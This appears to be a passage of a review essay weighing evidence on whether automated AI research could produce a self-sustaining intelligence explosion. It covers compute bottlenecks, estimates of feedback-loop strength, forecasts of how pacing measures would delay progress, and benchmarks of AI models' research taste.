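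A sixfold ceiling on the speed-up would still allow dramatic change. Algorithmic efficiency has recently risen about 2.5-fold a year, so a year at six times that pace would bring a gain of more than 200-fold. But the ceiling would rule out the event Davidson has in mind, a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year and without new hardware, which would take between 12 and 13 years at the recent pace.

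Davidson doubts that evidence from factories applies well to AI research. The studies cover cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas automation could change it many thousandfold. They also measure the number of workers but not differences in ability, which matter more in research than on a production line. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. The sample is small, but the result is a reason to think that a better researcher can achieve more with the same chips.

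Studies that follow an industry for longer also find higher values of σ, close to 1, perhaps because companies need time to reorganise around whichever input has become plentiful. Davidson suggests that fast AI researchers could reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks. This is speculative, since they might have to run many experiments to find the best new way of working.

AI researchers could stop unpromising trials early, design each trial to answer more questions, and make the code more efficient. They could also test ideas on smaller models and extrapolate. Developers took Muon from the NanoGPT contest into much larger models, which shows that a trial on a tiny model can predict success on a huge one. In Whitfill and Wu's model, however, researchers who can always learn what they need from trials a thousandth of full size get only a one-time thousandfold increase in the number of trials.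 To keep accelerating, they would have to learn from ever smaller trials.

Davidson's most important reply is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a company needs only half as much compute to train a model of a given ability, it can run twice as many experiments with such models on the same chips. Labour and experiments then both grow as algorithms improve. In Whitfill and Wu's equations, F would eventually rise in proportion to A whatever the value of σ, so a fixed stock of chips would not impose a ceiling. The condition for an explosion would be φ + λ > 1, even if researchers and experiments were strong complements.

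This reply fails if researchers need near-frontier experiments. When algorithms improve, a company also uses them in its largest models, so each experiment at that scale takes as large a share of its chips as before. Davidson answers that such experiments have been getting scarcer for ten years, because training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. Training compute has been rising four- to fivefold a year and total chip capacity 3.3-fold, which supports the claim about scarcity. The claim about progress is less secure, because the bigger training runs may have produced much of it.

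Davidson thinks that σ in AI research most likely lies between 0.83 and 1, which would put the ceiling at about 30 times the present pace or higher. Limited compute would then hardly matter in the early stages of an explosion but could well end it later. Davidson very tentatively puts the chance of the 100,000-fold gain in a year at 10 to 40 per cent. The case rests partly on an intuition, formed in conversations with AI researchers, that a ceiling below ten times the present pace is implausible. Davidson acknowledges that a sceptic could simply disagree.

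### Gains that grow with the size of the run

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence that bigger training runs produced much of the progress, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started from an earlier estimate that algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out where the gain came from, they trained small models with and without the main inventions of the period and measured how much compute each saved. Together, these inventions made training less than 10 times more efficient. Inventions that they knew only from other studies multiplied that gain by less than 10, so the total gain for small models was less than 100-fold.

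Most of the remainder came from two changes that save more compute as training runs get bigger. Developers replaced the LSTM, an older network that reads text one step at a time, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They also found a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it trains on. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high level of error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated such differences to the training budgets of 2023 and could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold. The two changes made up 88 per cent of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

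This kind of gap widens as companies add computing power, even if nobody invents anything new. If a company switched to transformers and then only bought more chips, its advantage over the LSTM would grow every year, and a chart of algorithmic progress would keep rising. With a fixed stock of chips, that part of the growth would stop. A 22,000-fold gain in eleven years is about 2.5-fold a year, while a gain of under 100-fold over the same period is at most 1.5-fold a year. At the slower rate, Davidson's 100,000-fold gain would equal more than 27 years of progress instead of 12 or 13.

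The finding also weakens the argument that better algorithms reduce the computing power experiments need. If most gains appear only in large runs, small trials still need almost as much computing power as before, and a company cannot count on running many more of them. However, Gundlach and colleagues could already see the transformer's lead growing in models of at most 29 million weights, thousands of times smaller than frontier models, so a careful series of small trials may reveal which ideas will work at full size.

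Other evidence suggests that progress at small scale has been faster than this. The compute needed to match GPT-2, a small model by today's standards, has fallen 700-fold since 2019, and contestants made the NanoGPT speedrun about 30 times faster between May 2024 and March 2026. Gundlach and colleagues left some sources of progress out of their total, including better training data, because the estimates were too uncertain. But contestants tuning everything for one small target also find tricks that don't help large models.

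Frontier models are also far larger than models with millions of weights, and the reconstruction covers only the first stage of training up to 2023. It leaves out reinforcement learning, which has since produced many of the gains in programming and mathematics. So Gundlach and colleagues give good reason to expect slower algorithmic progress on a fixed stock of chips than the historical trend suggests, but how much slower is uncertain.

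### What a six-week delay would change

Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model led forecasters to estimate how much a single large training run matters. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, announced on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

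The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, expects it to make almost no difference to when AI becomes dangerous. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the group's model gives a median delay of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. Amodei was addressing a different question, how Anthropic compares with its competitors.

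The estimate assumes that research continues during the six weeks. Anthropic's staff and its AI models can keep running experiments, and the pretraining run that starts in January can use whatever they find in the meantime. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) also consider it plausible that further training of existing models, without new pretraining, would be enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If new abilities depended mainly on larger pretraining runs, as one might expect from the work of Gundlach and colleagues, the delay would set progress back by much closer to the full six weeks.

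Forecasters have used similar methods to estimate the effect of other restrictions, including Amodei's proposal that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for AI research.

| Restriction | Estimated delay | Milestone | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait before each new model does AI research | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research | Lifland |
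| 60- to 90-day wait before each new model does AI research | About 2 months | Full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| Limit of 15 per cent on the share of compute for research into capabilities | About a year | Intelligence explosion | Larsen and Dean |

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) run the group's model themselves and explain that waiting periods achieve so little because research carries on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. A limit on research compute has a much larger effect because it slows every experiment. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) call their figure of a year a rough estimate. In one example, a company starts out using 64 per cent of its compute for capabilities research, so a 15 per cent limit would remove about three quarters of that research compute.

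These estimates are not independent evidence against the sceptics, because they come from forecasters who already expect an intelligence explosion and built that view into their model. The forecasters do regard experimental compute as a serious constraint, but even with the 15 per cent limit they still expect an explosion, about a year later. If σ is as low as in manufacturing, they are wrong, and a shortage of chips for experiments would limit the speed-up in research to about sixfold at most. If σ is close to 1, or if better algorithms keep reducing the compute that useful experiments need, a shortage of chips would not stop the loop until AI had advanced a long way. The evidence from AI companies does not yet show which is true, so limited compute is a good reason to doubt that software alone could sustain an acceleration for long, but a weak reason to expect no large acceleration.

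## Whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself

Even if a company had all the chips it wanted and AI that could do every research job, progress could still slow down. This would happen if each advance were so much harder than the last that better AI researchers could not keep up, which is the sceptics' third premise. In 2026 several writers tried to measure the strength of this feedback loop. Their estimates run from about a tenth of what a self-sustaining acceleration requires to slightly more than enough.

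### Why ideas get harder to find

A field can make each discovery only once, and researchers usually make the easy ones first. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of large gains that AI developers cannot repeat: removing duplicated text from their training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. Some improvements also have a limit. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if a program already runs at half the speed a chip allows, better code can at most double its speed.

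The agents that worked on the NanoGPT speedrun found cheap improvements at first, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. The returns on human labour fell much more slowly. This evidence comes from a single run on a target that people had already worked on for years, so agents may take longer to run out of ideas on other targets.

There is similar evidence for the field as a whole. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas compared AI progress with research spending. According to Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, they found that progress had sped up but each unit cost more than the last, and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

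Whitfill and Wu model algorithmic progress as dA/dt = θA^φ F^λ, where A is algorithmic efficiency, F is research effort, and φ is below 1 if ideas get harder to find. If φ = 0, a team of constant size adds the same absolute amount to A every year. If the first doubling then takes one year, the second takes two and the third takes four. AI companies have avoided such a slowdown by hiring more people and buying more chips.

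The same arithmetic explains why full automation would not guarantee acceleration. If a company replaced a thousand researchers with a thousand equally good AI systems, and then neither improved them nor added more, its progress would slow just as before. For progress to accelerate, each improvement in AI must add enough research effort to outweigh the greater difficulty of the next one.

### The condition for a self-sustaining loop

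Cunningham and colleagues divide the feedback loop into three links. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms. They treat research effort as a single quantity combining human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute.

Each link has an elasticity. Let c be the percentage by which capability rises when algorithmic efficiency, A, rises by 1 per cent, and let ε be the percentage by which research effort rises when capability rises by 1 per cent. A 1 per cent rise in A then affects the rate of discovery, dA/dt, in two ways. The rate changes by φ per cent directly, because researchers start from better algorithms but have fewer easy ideas left. It also rises by λ × ε × c per cent, because better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI does more research.

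Progress speeds up if A grows by a larger percentage each year. For that, a 1 per cent rise in A must raise dA/dt by more than 1 per cent:

φ + λεc > 1

Subtracting φ from both sides and dividing by 1 − φ, which is positive if ideas get harder to find, gives

[λ/(1 − φ)] × ε × c > 1

The fraction in brackets is the return to research, r. Ho and Whitfill (2025) explain in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that doubling the research input multiplies the efficiency of AI software by 2^r. Efficiency therefore doubles when r = 1 and quadruples when r = 2.

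The whole left-hand side is the strength of the loop. With outside inputs held constant, growth slows if the strength is below 1, stays steady if it is 1, and accelerates if it is above 1.

A loop with a strength below 1 can still matter a great deal, because in practice outside inputs do grow. If the elasticities stay constant, a loop of strength s eventually multiplies the pace of progress those inputs would produce alone by 1/(1 − s). Progress is 1.25 times as fast at a strength of 0.2, twice as fast at 0.5, and ten times as fast at 0.9. The speed-up would last only as long as companies kept adding chips or people.

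### Putting numbers into the condition

Nobody can observe λ and φ directly. But when algorithms improve at a steady rate, r equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues use estimates that algorithmic efficiency triples each year and that staff and experimental compute have each roughly tripled each year. That makes r equal to ln 3 / ln 3, or 1.

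To estimate c, they measure capability using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They define capability as e raised to the power of a model's ECI score, so one ECI point is one unit on a logarithmic scale. Across past models, the score rises by about 6.5 points when the natural logarithm of training compute rises by 1. They assume that better algorithms help as much as the equivalent amount of extra compute, which makes c about 6.5. Doubling algorithmic efficiency therefore adds about 4.5 points.

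For ε, the response of research effort to capability, they have almost no evidence. They therefore work out how large it would have to be:

1 × ε × 6.5 > 1, so ε > 0.154

For the feedback to sustain itself, each ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15 per cent, or 17 per cent if the growth is compounded exactly. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds 4.5 points, which at that rate is just enough to double research effort, and this doubles algorithmic efficiency again. Anthropic would therefore meet the condition if the one-point step from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by 15 per cent.

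Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate of the actual response. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet appeared in early 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. That model was 16 points below Opus 4.8. In a survey that Anthropic published in April 2026, its engineers reported a fourfold uplift from using Claude. If the whole gain came over those 16 points and applied to all research effort, the response was ln 4 / 16 = 0.087, or about 9 per cent per point. The strength of the loop was then 0.087 × 6.5, or 0.56. To reach the threshold, research effort would have had to rise almost twelvefold (e^(16/6.5)) over the same 16 points.

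On these numbers, AI progress is not sustaining itself, though a feedback loop of strength 0.56 would eventually make it more than twice as fast as it would be without feedback. In a note on the paper, two economists at METR call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

The 9 per cent figure calls for caution because it is an average over more than a year, while the condition concerns the present. If the engineers' entire gain came from the last nine of the 16 points, the recent response would be ln 4 / 9, or about 15 per cent, which is at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the response has been rising, and point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The calculation also mixes two models, since the survey appeared in the documentation for Claude Mythos Preview,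 while the 16 points are the lead of Opus 4.8.

The return to research is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress between 1.5-fold and 10-fold a year. Changing only this estimate in their formula changes the threshold substantially.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Return to research | Extra effort needed per ECI point | Rise in effort needed over 16 points |
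|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small pretraining runs) | 0.37 | 42% | 790-fold |
| 2.5-fold (frontier pretraining runs) | 0.83 | 18% | 19-fold |
| 3-fold (their choice) | 1.00 | 15% | 12-fold |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of training) | 1.14 | 13% | 9-fold |
| 10-fold (all stages of training) | 2.10 | 7% | 3-fold |

If algorithms improve tenfold a year, a fourfold rise in research effort would already have been more than enough. But the tenfold estimate dates from 2026, and research effort may also have grown faster by then, which would mean a lower return for the same progress. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had risen 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this growth out of their calculation because AI models probably still accounted for a small part of research spending, though no company has published the figure.

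The value of 6.5 depends on the assumption that a better algorithm raises capability as much as extra chips would. Gundlach and colleagues found that the most valuable algorithms save more compute in larger training runs, which contradicts this assumption. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which capability equals T times whichever is smaller, A or T, where T is training compute. With a fixed stock of chips, capability would stop rising once A reached T, no matter how good the AI researchers were. They also suggest a more hopeful explanation for the finding, which is that developers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they kept buying chips. If so, researchers with a fixed stock would look for algorithms that suit smaller runs.

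### More labour is not the same as more research effort

If AI helps engineers get four times as much done, research effort rises by much less than fourfold. Research effort includes experimental compute, which faster coding does not increase, and engineering is only part of the labour.

The size of this effect depends on how much labour contributes to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If a company divides its budget sensibly, an input's share of spending equals its elasticity, which is roughly the percentage by which research effort rises when that input rises by 1 per cent. With a share of one third, four times as much labour raises research effort by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. Spread over 16 ECI points, that is only 3 per cent per point, which reduces the loop's strength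 from 0.56 to 0.19. To raise research effort twelvefold through labour alone, a company would need about 1,600 times as much labour.

Even these figures assume that labour's share stays at a third. If labour is a poor substitute for compute, its contribution shrinks as it becomes plentiful. But more capable AI may help people choose better experiments and so learn more from the same chips, which a figure for labour alone does not count. The 3 per cent estimate is still closer than the 9 per cent one to what the formula requires.

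Another estimate of the response, ε, uses spending on AI researchers instead of surveys. Cunningham and colleagues show that, under simple assumptions, ε equals γ × S, where S is the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers and γ measures how well a more capable model substitutes for more copies of a weaker one. Older studies imply a γ between 0.15 and 0.3. At 0.3, the loop sustains itself only once S is more than half. At 0.15, it falls slightly short even if a company spends its whole research budget on running AI researchers.

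The values of γ come from combining two studies of different tasks and earlier models, so they could be quite inaccurate. But the formula explains why the loop may strengthen without any change in how useful each model is for its price. As a company moves its research budget from salaries to AI labour, a better model improves a larger part of the work.

### Growth spurts

The strength of the loop can also fall after it has passed 1, so that an acceleration starts and then fades. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and think AI will probably be better at improving some parts of model training than others. Suppose training consists of two necessary processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced the compute for that process to zero, training would become only twice as efficient. The acceleration would stop unless AI learned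 to improve the other process too.

An acceleration could also remain confined to a few abilities. The loop needs AI that is good at improving algorithms, but that AI need not be good at law, medicine or running a company. Progress might be very fast in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the results, and much slower in work that depends on scarce data. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They add that it might not stay narrow, because a system excellent at improving algorithms could discover how to learn other things from much less data.

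### The earlier case for an explosion

Sceptics had usually pointed to hardware, but Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025), examined what would happen if AI could run the entire development cycle, from framing research questions to testing the finished system. Doubling the software's efficiency would then double the number of AI researchers that the same chips could run. If that also doubles research effort, ε × c equals 1, and the condition for acceleration becomes r > 1.

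Eth and Davidson compared how quickly software had become more efficient in several fields with how quickly research inputs had grown. They estimated returns between 1 and 4, almost all of which would be above the threshold. Estimates that Tadepalli collected from other studies are less favourable.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision, first study | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
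| Computer vision, second study | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Language models are the most relevant field, and the only one whose whole range is above 1. But these returns do not show that full automation would cause an explosion. They come from years when companies were also buying more chips for experiments, and counting only researchers as the input attributes to them progress that the chips made possible. With the chips fixed, twice as many AI researchers would also produce less than twice as much research effort, so r would have to be above 1 by some margin for an explosion to follow.

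When r is close to the threshold, whether it is above or below also makes little practical difference for a long time. Suppose φ is 0.5 and AI has automated all research. After a hundredfold gain in efficiency, algorithms would be improving at about 1.6 times the original rate if r is 1.2, and about 0.6 times if r is 0.8. The first case counts as a software-only intelligence explosion and the second does not, but a hundredfold gain is five years of progress at the recent pace of 2.5-fold a year.

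### Separate conditions for capability and efficiency

Tadepalli, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, objects to these models' assumption that research is a single quantity, so that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. If so, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible, and therefore separates what AI can do from how cheaply it does it.

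In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many tasks that depend on one another. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can perform, and efficiency is the amount of work AI does on them per unit of inference compute. If only efficiency improved, AI would finish its own tasks quickly and then wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improved, a fixed amount of AI labour would be spread over a growing number of tasks. An explosion therefore requires both to improve fast enough, because faster progress in one cannot make up for slow progress in the other.

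Each condition requires a return above 1. The return for efficiency is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli estimates from four sources that efficiency has grown 2.5-fold a year, a logarithmic growth rate of 0.92. Research effort, measured by the number of staff, has grown about 2.4-fold a year, a logarithmic rate of 0.86. The return is therefore 0.92/0.86 = 1.07.

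The return for capability takes more steps to estimate, because nobody has a full list of research tasks and which of them AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of this growth to software and the rest to more compute. The task lengths in METR's test suite imply that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. Dividing the resulting rate by the growth of research effort, and adjusting for how strongly the tasks depend on one another, gives a return of 3.45.

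Both figures are very uncertain. The 95 per cent interval is 0.60 to 8.22 for capability and 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from its plausible range. An explosion occurred in 49 per cent of the simulations. In another 37 per cent only the capability condition held, in 7 per cent only the efficiency condition held, and in the remaining 7 per cent neither did. Tadepalli warns against reading 49 per cent as the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs.

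The model includes only inference compute, which runs the AI researchers. It therefore leaves out shortages of chips for training and experiments, two of the main ways a lack of chips could stop the loop. The 49 per cent describes how often AI could supply enough research labour, and a model with those limits would produce fewer explosions. Tadepalli also leaves out some things that would make an explosion more likely. In the model, people always keep a share of the tasks, and AI that chose research directions better than any human would count only as more efficient.

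The capability estimate may be too high because METR's 96 tasks are tidier than real research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) reports that, at an 80 per cent success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Tadepalli's calculation uses only the growth of the horizon, so this gap does not affect it directly. But Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations imply. If the other inputs are right, the capability condition would hold until the doubling time lengthened from 131 days to about 450.

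In Tadepalli's equations, if a loop meets both conditions, the overall level of AI technology becomes infinite on a definite date. That result depends on feedback being immediate. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that such growth is impossible unless the time each cycle of the loop takes rapidly approaches zero. Developers still take months to build each frontier model, so a loop that met Tadepalli's conditions could accelerate for a long time without behaving as the equations predict.

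### The case that the loop is much too weak

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), Naam estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be "roughly 5–10×" stronger to sustain itself. Naam credits Cunningham and colleagues' model in a chart of the loop's strength, but their own rough calculation implies that the loop would need to be only about 1.8 times stronger.

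In that model, a gap of 5 to 10 times means a loop strength between 0.1 and 0.2. If the return to research is still 1 and c is still 6.5, research effort rises by only 1.5 to 3 per cent for each ECI point. Cunningham and colleagues' figure was 9 per cent, but it assumes that the engineers' fourfold uplift applies to all research effort. Giving labour a weight of one third is enough to produce a gap like Naam's. The loop is then about 5 times too weak with a fourfold uplift in labour, and about 11 times with a twofold uplift.

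Naam's range is therefore a reasonable estimate of the loop's recent strength and less sensitive to the problem with averages. With labour at one third, the loop would be at the threshold now only if the whole fourfold uplift had come within the last three ECI points. A higher return to research would narrow the gap but not close it. If algorithms improve tenfold a year and research effort still grows threefold, a loop that seemed 5 times too weak would be about 2.5 times too weak.

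The estimate is much weaker evidence about what happens as AI takes over more of the work. Naam argues that even fully autonomous improvement would probably not run away, because research has diminishing returns and keeping up the pace requires exponentially more resources. According to Smith's summary, Naam also relies on OpenAI data showing that AI can automate only short stretches of research, and sees no acceleration in progress so far. Current limits on automation explain why the loop is weak, but they would not apply to AI that could do all the research. Naam still expects AI to improve incredibly fast compared with nearly any other technology, and concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

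### Which inputs drive the disagreement

Much of the difference between these estimates comes from the periods they describe. Naam, like Cunningham and colleagues, asks whether the loop can sustain itself with the help AI gives researchers now. Tadepalli's conditions concern the long run, after AI has taken over ever more tasks, and Eth and Davidson start with AI that already does everything. A loop five times too weak today could still meet Tadepalli's conditions later, but the simulations do not show how long that would take.

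Among the measurable inputs, the speed of algorithmic progress matters most. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the growth of efficiency exactly would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24 per cent. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth ended in one. This rate is very uncertain, as Tadepalli's four sources show. The prices of running openly available models suggest that efficiency grows 3.2-fold a year, which would make the return 1.36. The algorithmic gains that Gundlach and colleagues found did not depend on the size of the training run amount to only about 1.1-fold a year, which would make the return 0.1.

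Changing the definition of research effort can also reverse the answer. Tadepalli counts only staff, whereas Cunningham and colleagues also count experimental compute and estimate that effort grows threefold a year. With their figure, Tadepalli's central estimate of the return for efficiency falls from 1.07 to 0.84, which is too low to produce an explosion. The return for capability falls to 2.7, still well above the threshold. The broader measure is better here because past efficiency gains came from more experiments as well as more people.

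The biggest unknown about the loop's present strength is how much research effort a more capable model adds. METR's note calls the link from capability to algorithmic progress the most uncertain in its model. Companies could measure this effect by giving some teams a newer model than others and comparing their results. They could also publish how much of their research budget they spend on running AI.

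The sceptics are right that automating research does not guarantee acceleration, and probably right that the loop cannot yet sustain itself. Diminishing returns alone are a weaker reason to think it never will. Most estimates of the return to research are close enough to the threshold of 1 that a fully automated laboratory could fall on either side of it. How soon the loop could sustain itself depends on how much of the remaining human work AI can take over.

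## Can AI do the open-ended part of research?

As AI takes over coding and running experiments, people are left to decide what to study, what would count as an answer and when to give up on an approach. The sceptics' fourth premise is that AI is weak at this open-ended work. If so, research will still need people and will move no faster than they can make these decisions. Several studies in 2026 tested the premise. AI models beat experts at choosing experiments when the models had a score to improve, but wrote poor papers when they had to decide for themselves what to test.

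### Checkable tasks and research taste

A task is checkable if a program can measure how well someone has done it. Speeding up a training run is checkable, because a program can time the run. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) calls these "number-go-up tasks" and points out that someone still has to decide which numbers are worth raising, and why.

Researchers call the skill behind such decisions research taste. *TastyBench*, an earlier attempt to measure it, divides it into strategic taste, which is choosing what question to pursue, and tactical taste, which is choosing how to pursue it. Tactical taste is fairly easy to test by giving several researchers the same goal and resources and seeing who gets furthest. Strategic taste is much harder to test because it may take years to find out whether a question was worth asking.

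### Choosing experiments when there is a score

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured tactical taste with eight tasks from AI research, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning an existing model. The model under test could only describe experiments and interpret their results. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code, so no model could score higher by being a better programmer. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and compared the models with the best human attempt on each task.

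They express the result as a compute multiplier. If an expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a certain score and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5's multiplier was 2.3, roughly as if it had reached the experts' final scores in 17 hours instead of 40. The 95 per cent interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because results varied greatly between tasks. An average attempt cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert.

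The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores relative to the experts', regardless of how long the models took, have doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The models' speed at finding good solutions is improving much faster than the quality of the solutions they end up with.

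To look for new ideas, Jaffe and Sherburn also had Claude Fable 5.0 compare 540 of the models' final submissions with the published literature. Every submission tuned a known recipe, combined published methods or modified one of them, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. But the same was true of the human experts, who modified a published method in only 8 per cent of their submissions. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for trying new ideas to be worthwhile.

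The models did worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from luck. These experts began by measuring how much the score varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

The models also seem to depend on having a clear score. In four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the data that models normally use to check their progress, and Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The experts had also worked with the score in view, so nobody knows how much hiding it would have slowed them.

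### Answering a question without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents research questions that came with no score. They took one question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. An agent running Opus 4.8 had to write its own paper on the question, and researchers who wrote the original paper then graded it as conference reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. The agent cannot look up the answer, and the reviewers have spent months on the same problem.

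One question was about the personas a language model can take on and how far developers can control them. The other required the agent to find a way to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, further credits for chips, and web access.

The authors rejected both papers, scoring the persona paper 2 and the other 1 on a scale of 1 to 6. The agents repaired faulty servers and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no technical help, so engineering was not the problem. Their first hypotheses were also reasonable and resembled the authors' own early ideas.

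When those hypotheses ran into difficulty, the agents dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few detectors, found that they failed, and wrote a paper arguing that the approach could not work, a conclusion that Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called "a huge leap". Both agents could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and pointed out many of the faults that the authors later found. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but neither started again with a new approach, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

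Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. The reviewers were co-authors of the evaluation, and some of the team that designed it are known for arguing that runaway self-improvement is not imminent. Kirgis and colleagues disclose all this and have released the reviews. Their collaborators had thought success possible, giving a median 30 per cent chance of a "weak accept" or better.

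They also repeated the second question with a different model and scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. That agent found better data but again ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. It also managed its budget badly, but in the opposite way, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days. More money or time would probably not have helped much, because the reviewers objected mainly to the agents' choice of experiments and their reasoning.

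AI-written papers have sometimes passed peer review. In 2025, one of three that the company Sakana submitted to a conference workshop scored above the acceptance threshold. But reviewers at AI conferences are overstretched, and when NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that a second committee would reject about half the papers the first accepted. Developers can also submit many papers and publicise only the successes. A detailed rejection by someone who has worked on the question for months is therefore better evidence about an agent's ability than an acceptance by a hurried reviewer.

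### Judging and choosing ideas

Strategic taste has no agreed measure, so most experimenters compare models with people. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models prefer the same AI safety research proposals as experienced researchers do. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

People found this hard as well. Before the discussions, one researcher's preference matched another's only 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only the pairs of proposals for which a researcher felt confident and saw a large difference in quality. On the remaining 92 pairs, they estimate that other researchers would agree with the preferred choice 77 per cent of the time. The models picked the preferred proposal between 41 and 60 per cent of the time, and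 only Fable 5, at 60 per cent, did better than chance. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although Baig and colleagues count both among the leading models on general benchmarks for agents.

Part of this is because the models tend to pick the proposal that answers its question more directly, even though they are instructed to judge the quality of the research. When the two proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 69 per cent of the time. This implies that it agreed with them on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that shared a question, so a better prompt might close much of the gap.

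A reader of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and the models could not search the web. The test measures agreement with researchers, who may be wrong about which projects would succeed, so a model with better judgement than theirs could get a low score.

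*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the scientific literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with work published in 2026. The models matched human researchers in broad directions but fell far behind in concrete approaches. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found almost the reverse in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

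These findings are compatible. A model can design a sound study without being able to predict which methods a field will use next year. Following a field's general direction also doesn't require finding a question that improves on that direction. Neither result is evidence that models are good at finding important questions that people have missed.

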